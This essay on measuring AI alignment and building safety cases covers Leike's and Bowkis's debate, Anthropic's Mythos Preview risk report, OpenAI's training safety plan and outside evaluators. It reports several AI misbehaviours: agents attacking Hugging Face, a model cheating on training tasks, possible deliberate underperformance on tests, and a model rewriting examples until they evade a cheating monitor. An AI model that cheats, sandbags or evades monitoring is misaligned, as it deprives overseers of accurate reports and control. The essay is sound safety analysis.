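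He also thinks alignment researchers don't have to check superhuman work at first, because they only need an AI that is about as good at alignment research as they are and that they have reason to trust. They could understand its work because it would be in their own field. If people can work out how to align a superintelligence, such an AI could too, and faster.

Wen and colleagues' experience gives this some support. They could understand the agents' methods in far less time than it would have taken to invent them. They also recognised the tricks once they saw them.

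Leike admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which competent judges may disagree. These include exercising research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. He thinks agents could make up for poor taste by trying many ideas, filtering the results and repeating the most interesting experiments, and says researchers spend only a small part of their time on such decisions. But decisions that take little time can still determine whether research succeeds. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents did the time-consuming work well but failed because of a few bad choices early on.

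Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, reply that a metric does not remove the fuzzy part of the work, because someone still has to decide what a higher score shows about the behaviour people care about. For example, everyone could see the drop in instruction-following scores, but it took judgement to decide whether the methods had preserved the models' abilities. It is much harder to decide whether a PGR of 0.97 between two small models is relevant to people supervising a superintelligence.

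Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. For example, most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't define "bus". But Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. If developers train agents on reviewers' approval, the agents learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, so most of the remaining errors will be ones that reviewers miss.

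Suppose a body of research contains 100 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 91 errors and miss 19. Training then cuts the obvious errors to 10 but makes the agents' arguments more persuasive, which raises the number of subtle errors to 30. Reviewers now catch only 12 errors and miss 28, so the research looks much better to them even though more errors get through.

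These numbers are invented, and training might reduce subtle errors too. But Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect agents' errors to be hard to spot. Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" in a test that the model is not supposed to recognise as a test. Agents may also produce more research than anyone can review carefully, and some of it may eventually rest on arguments that people can't follow. Agents that share a model may make the same errors, which makes it harder to combine their results.

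All of this can happen without the agent wanting to deceive anyone. In most sciences, later work would eventually expose the errors, but in alignment a developer might release a dangerous system before that happens.

Carlsmith identifies another weakness in Leike's argument. When people review a colleague's work, they usually have good reason to believe the colleague was trying to get the right answer. They have less reason to believe this of an AI, so they would have to check its work more thoroughly to be equally confident in it. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing human work is good, so it is unclear whose judgement an agent should match.

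### What would decide between them

Researchers could test these two views by measuring how often experts accept wrong conclusions from agents and from people. If Leike is right, experts should catch agents' errors about as reliably as they catch those of human colleagues, at least until agents become better researchers than people. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, experts should miss a larger share of agents' errors than of people's, and that share should grow as developers train agents harder on human approval.

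To measure this, researchers need questions that look open to the reviewers but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using projects that people finished after a model's training cutoff. An agent would continue the work from the early notes and code, and researchers would compare its conclusions with the original team's. If people new to the project did the same, reviewers could judge both sets of conclusions without knowing which were the agent's.

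They also suggest using tasks that an expert can check but a non-expert can't. The non-experts would stand in for today's researchers, and the experts would know which conclusions were wrong. Their third suggestion is to have one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. That would give an exact count of the missed errors, but deliberate errors may differ from the ones agents make by accident.

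Better results on existing metrics could also support Leike's side. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked on production models and on fuzzy tasks with known answers, developers could use it to train agents to judge research. The attempt on Claude Sonnet 4 was a first step toward this. It failed, but it tested only one method.

Conceptual research is harder to test in these ways because few of its questions have answers yet. Some ideas about deceptive models were once purely theoretical, but researchers can now test them with experiments. Evaluators could ask an agent to judge those ideas as they stood before the experiments, but only if its training data ended before then. Models that old are much weaker than the ones laboratories want to use for research.

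## How can imperfect evidence support a judgement of safety?

Developers have to decide by a deadline whether a model is safe enough to release, even though "safe enough" is not precisely defined. They can't wait until experts agree on what the evidence means, and every kind of evidence they have is incomplete.

| Kind of evidence | What it shows | Main gap | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
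| Behavioural tests | How the model acts in the situations tested | Untested situations, and models that recognise the test | Scenarios closer to real work, and checks with test recognition suppressed |
| Planted-flaw tests | Whether an audit finds a flaw that is certainly there | Real flaws may be better hidden | Many flaws planted in different ways, and some that arose naturally |
| Evidence from a model's internals | What the model may represent without writing it down | Tools can suggest explanations that are plausible but wrong | Experiments that change the supposed cause |
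| Predictions stated in advance | Whether someone understands the model well enough to be right about new cases | Vague predictions are easy to count as successes | A number, a named measure and a date |
| Incidents in use | Failures that happen under real conditions | Undetected incidents, and no count of the times nothing went wrong | Records of near misses and of total use |
| Independent replication | Whether a result holds for another team, model or method | Outsiders often lack access, and a copy can repeat the original's mistakes | Access to unreleased models, and a different method |

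### Predictions, incidents and replication

Researchers can usually find an explanation that fits a result they have already seen. A prediction is better evidence because it can turn out wrong, provided people can check it. Nobody could fully check Zvi Mowshowitz's forecast that later Claude models would recognise tests better, because Anthropic had no figure for test awareness that Opus 4.6 did not put in writing. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare behaviour were easier to check because the team could compare the predicted numbers with the true values.

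Developers miss chances to make such predictions. Anthropic saw Mythos Preview cheat on some training tasks before any staff used the model, but couldn't tell how this would carry over to real work. After the model misbehaved in real use, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised such behaviour. It deliberately made them unlike its tests, and didn't try to reproduce the settings where staff had seen the misbehaviour. It could have predicted in writing how much misbehaviour in real work would fall. A fall of about that size would have supported its account of the cause, and a much smaller one would have counted against it.

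Incident records can reveal a danger that tests were never set up to find. Outside testers have usually examined a model in its final form, shortly before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were at a much earlier stage of development, so such testing could not have caught them, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. (Apollo tests models for scheming.)

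The number of incidents depends heavily on what counts as one. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Florida's attorney general had earlier asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT and, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, cited tens of thousands of incidents. Mowshowitz would count every attempt at misconduct, even one that a safeguard stopped or the model abandoned. This seems right for a safety record, because near misses are more common than disasters and so give investigators more to learn from. But a company will appear to have become more dangerous when it starts counting them.

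Even a well-documented incident takes judgement to interpret. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output Greenblatt described as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

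Replication can show how widely a finding applies. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained a copy of the auditing-game model, two prompting tricks that had sometimes exposed the original's hidden aim almost never worked on the copy. Without this result, an auditor might have thought the tricks worked on hidden aims in general. But the copy was trained on the same invented documents as the original, so it couldn't show whether a flaw with a different origin would look similar. Repeating the same method mainly guards against chance and carelessness, and usually won't reveal a mistake in the method itself.

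Outsiders can't replicate most of what laboratories report about unreleased models. They can run the public audit Petri on a released model, but they can't search Anthropic's training records or repeat a test on a model that only its employees use.

### Claims, arguments and defeaters

A safety case uses such evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to AI on the principle that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. This puts the burden of proof on developers, who can no longer just say that nobody has found a problem.

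Suppose a company wants to claim that a coding agent is safe enough for its own staff to use for six months. It might divide this into two smaller claims, that the agent is unlikely to attempt sabotage and that monitoring would catch most attempts. It might support the first with 10,000 clean test runs. It then needs to argue that the tests resemble the agent's real work, because the 3/n bound applies to that work only if they do.

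Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument may fail. The evidence may be unreliable, for instance if the program that graded the runs missed subtle sabotage. It may be sound but irrelevant if the agent recognised the tests. Or the claim may be false, as an act of sabotage in real use would show. The company has to answer each defeater with more evidence, narrow its claim, or admit that some doubt remains. Finding no defeaters is reassuring only if the reviewers had the time, skill and access to find them.

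Safety cases for AI are still rough. Anthropic has published outlines of some safety cases for more dangerous models, and says a full one could easily be hundreds of pages long. Ideally, a safety case would establish an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, but Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world is probably out of reach.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments for an AI system's safety into four types. A developer can argue that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried (inability), that safeguards such as monitoring would stop it (control), or that it won't try to cause one even though it could (trustworthiness). The developer can also rely on the judgement of AI advisers that people already have reason to trust (deference).

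Inability is the easiest of these to test, because testers can ask a model to do its best at a dangerous task and see whether it fails. More capable models pass more of those tasks, so developers must rely more on control and trustworthiness. Alignment research matters most for trustworthiness, where nearly all the measurement problems arise. Deference requires developers to have already solved those problems for the advisers.

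### Anthropic's argument about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview has the same parts as a safety case, though Anthropic doesn't call it one. Its main claim is that the risk is very low, though higher than for earlier models. The claim covers only what the model might do on its own initiative, such as tampering with safety research, hiding a backdoor in code, corrupting the training data of later models, or escaping from the company's control. It leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people.

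Anthropic could mostly no longer argue that Mythos Preview was safe because it lacked dangerous abilities. The company thought the model might be able to carry out every task in the dangerous scenarios it considered, given enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to retry. Anthropic therefore relied on the narrower claim that the model couldn't do these things secretly and reliably on the first attempt.

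Anthropic used SHADE-Arena to test whether Mythos Preview could complete a secret side task without revealing it. In transcripts with long written reasoning, the model succeeded unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, which is still low but compares with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview can probably recognise these tasks as tests, so it can't rule out that the model did badly on purpose to hide its ability.

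Anthropic also argued from its experience with earlier models, which had been in heavy use for months without showing signs of a consistent hidden goal. It believed these models were not capable of hiding one for that long, so if its training methods tended to produce such goals, it should have seen signs of them. The company gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a larger jump in capability than previous releases.

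For training, Anthropic relied partly on its monitor for cheating. To test how easily a model could evade it, Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor reliably caught. After one attempt, the monitor still flagged all of them often enough to count as severe. When Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% fell below that level. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train models against this monitor.

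Anthropic's separate assessments of attempts and of safeguards combine as a product. For any one scenario, the risk is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

The second factor, the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, has to be estimated for the attempts a misaligned model would actually make. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attempt. If safeguards stop 90% of attempts made at random moments, the risk is 0.1%. If the model instead waits for a gap in the monitoring, and safeguards stop only 20% of its attempts, the risk is 0.8%. Anthropic gives its ratings in words, so readers can't check how much it allowed for a model choosing when to act.

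Some defeaters appeared after the report was published. Anthropic revised it three days later. In the first version, the company said it believed it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. In the revised version, it claimed a path to "significant improvement" for at least the kinds of failure it had already identified in Mythos Preview. The evidence had not changed, but the original claim had gone beyond it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, a further report in August disclosed errors that included a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources were not monitored. Such an error weakens the argument from control even if the agents did nothing wrong.

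### When tests share a blind spot

Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as "often independent". How much they justify depends on whether that is true. Suppose a safe model passes a test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3, and that before any testing the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Each pass is then three times as likely from a safe model. If the model passes three tests, and the tests make their mistakes independently, the odds that it is safe are

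$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^3 = 27 \text{ to } 1,$$

which is a probability of 27/28, or about 96%.

Now suppose the tests share one blind spot, so that an unsafe model that passes one passes them all. The second and third passes then add no information, the odds are 3 to 1, and the probability of safety is 75%. The chance that the model is unsafe has risen from under 4% to 25%, although each test is as accurate as before and everyone has reported the results correctly. One new test without the blind spot would provide more evidence than both duplicates. If the model passed it, the odds would rise to 9 to 1, a 90% probability of safety.

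A laboratory will rarely know whether its tests share a blind spot. Let $c$ be the chance that they always agree, and suppose that otherwise they are independent. After $k$ passes, the odds of safety are

$$\frac{0.9\,c + 0.9^k(1-c)}{0.3\,c + 0.3^k(1-c)}.$$

If $c$ is 10%, three passes give odds of about 13.7 to 1, or 93%. Ten passes give 13.5 to 1, which is still 93%. If the tests were certainly independent, ten passes would give 99.998%. A small doubt about independence therefore limits how confident the laboratory can be, and more tests of the same kind can't raise that limit. The laboratory would make better use of its time by finding out whether the blind spot exists.

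Bowkis and colleagues argue that shared assumptions could make a safety assessment wrong even if all its parts are correct. They imagine an AI agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks low. But they might all assume the same theory of how models acquire their character, and if that theory is wrong, all ten fail as evidence.

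Different pieces of evidence are likely to share errors, because agents may share training data and internal weights, human reviewers may share biases, and studies may share methods and assumptions. Some overlaps are obvious, such as two papers using the same interpretability tool, but others can't be found by comparing papers in pairs. For example, if you toss two coins and record each result and whether they match, knowing one of these three facts doesn't help you predict either of the others, but knowing any two determines the third. The pattern of shared errors can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

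Anthropic's report has an overlap of this kind. The company gives several "independent" reasons to think that its training is fairly safe. Two of them are that monitoring of the training data found nothing too serious and that earlier models showed no hidden goals. Both assume that a badly misaligned model would leave visible signs. The evidence for that assumption comes partly from tests like SHADE-Arena, which a model skilled at hiding could also defeat. The training environments provide more independent evidence, because Anthropic can check, without relying on the model's behaviour, whether they reward seeking power. I would count these three reasons as closer to two independent ones.

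Bowkis and colleagues mention some partial remedies. Safety engineers have proposed Bayesian networks, which record how findings depend on each other and calculate what they jointly support, but these help only with dependencies that someone has thought of. Another remedy is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and to score them by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People could check a few studies more carefully than hundreds. But if the original studies share a false assumption, the condensed version could repeat it and still get a perfect score.

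### The Nimrod Review

Other industries have learned that a safety case can create false confidence. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its recently completed safety case had failed to deal with the hazard that caused the fire. In 2009 the Nimrod Review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the people responsible had treated the safety case as a paper exercise. They had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for decades, and they set out to document this rather than to find out whether it was true.

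Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson made it her main objection to safety cases. She argued that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will find evidence that it is, so engineers should instead look for ways it could cause harm.

An AI company has even stronger reasons to reach the convenient answer, since a delay costs it money and may let a competitor get ahead. Anthropic's argument from experience with earlier models resembles the argument that the Nimrod had always flown safely. The difference is that Anthropic explained why it expected any faults in earlier models to have come to light, and gave the argument less weight when the new model was less like the old ones. The Nimrod's long record should also have counted for less, because years of modification had changed the aircraft.

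Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having people who knew the aircraft write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. Writing the argument down, even badly, also has some value because it gives critics something specific to attack, which they lack when a company approves a model after an unrecorded meeting.

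### OpenAI's plan for training

OpenAI took up safety cases after the summer's incidents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any large reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models improve.

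OpenAI's proposal for safer training has three technical parts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should avoid rewarding misbehaviour, contain the model in a secure environment and monitor what it does. They should also measure whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that would block further work, and store records of agents' activity so that nobody can alter them. The proposal covers only training, not use by employees or customers.

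Some of the rules directly address the risk of confirmation bias. The guidelines call for written dissents, in which people imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior people, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

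Performance reviews for managers responsible for a run would also cover its safety case and the response to incidents. This gives managers a reason to take the safety case seriously but also, by Campbell's law, to classify incidents as minor. Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI followed them in full, but he doubts they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on lists of risks, which can omit risks nobody thought of.

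By November, OpenAI was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can limit the damage. During training, when the company is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring, and it tests the isolation by having its strongest models try to break out. As the calculation with three tests suggests, the layers protect less if they share a weakness. For example, if a model leaves its intentions out of its written reasoning, both monitoring and alignment tests that rely on that reasoning would work less well.

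### Reviewers from outside

Everyone with a veto under OpenAI's guidelines works for OpenAI. An outside reviewer has less to lose by disagreeing. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, so METR could judge evidence the public couldn't see.

METR has reached different verdicts on two Anthropic reports about Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis. It was much more critical of Anthropic's report on the danger of AI automating research and development. That report relied partly on a survey of people who used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judges that the report doesn't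 adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey was little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also shown that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys.

Because the case was written down, METR could identify the weak piece of evidence and explain what was wrong with it. But METR published this criticism in May, three months after the date of the report, and by then Anthropic was using a more capable model. METR notes that the review doesn't apply to Mythos Preview. For that model, Anthropic had an internal team examine the redacted passages and promised some external reviewers access.

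A reviewer of a finished report also depends on what the company chose to put in it. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company while it develops a model, could look for what it left out. In September 2026, after Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and to give them "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

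Their tasks are fairly narrow. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will examine models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating, so it checks the tests' construct validity rather than the models. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

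Apollo's work comes closest to testing a safety case. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't elicit subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. If the last claim is false, a clean record in tests and internal use is weaker evidence, so Apollo would do well to examine that claim early.

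Critics say this isn't what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance.

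Employees may also be more careful about what they say after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak and could weaken work with outside experts. OpenAI says the three researchers broke its rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't tell from these statements what happened, but employees may tell an assessor less whichever side is right.

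Mowshowitz points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which seems to me the largest gap. OpenAI's safety cases depend on managers using their vetoes and on staff reporting incidents honestly. An assessor who studies only models and tests wouldn't notice if a manager had overruled a well-founded dissent.

The agreement with Apollo protects readers in one way, because OpenAI can't ask for something to be removed from Apollo's reports simply because it is unfavourable. OpenAI can still ask for confidential details to be removed. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.
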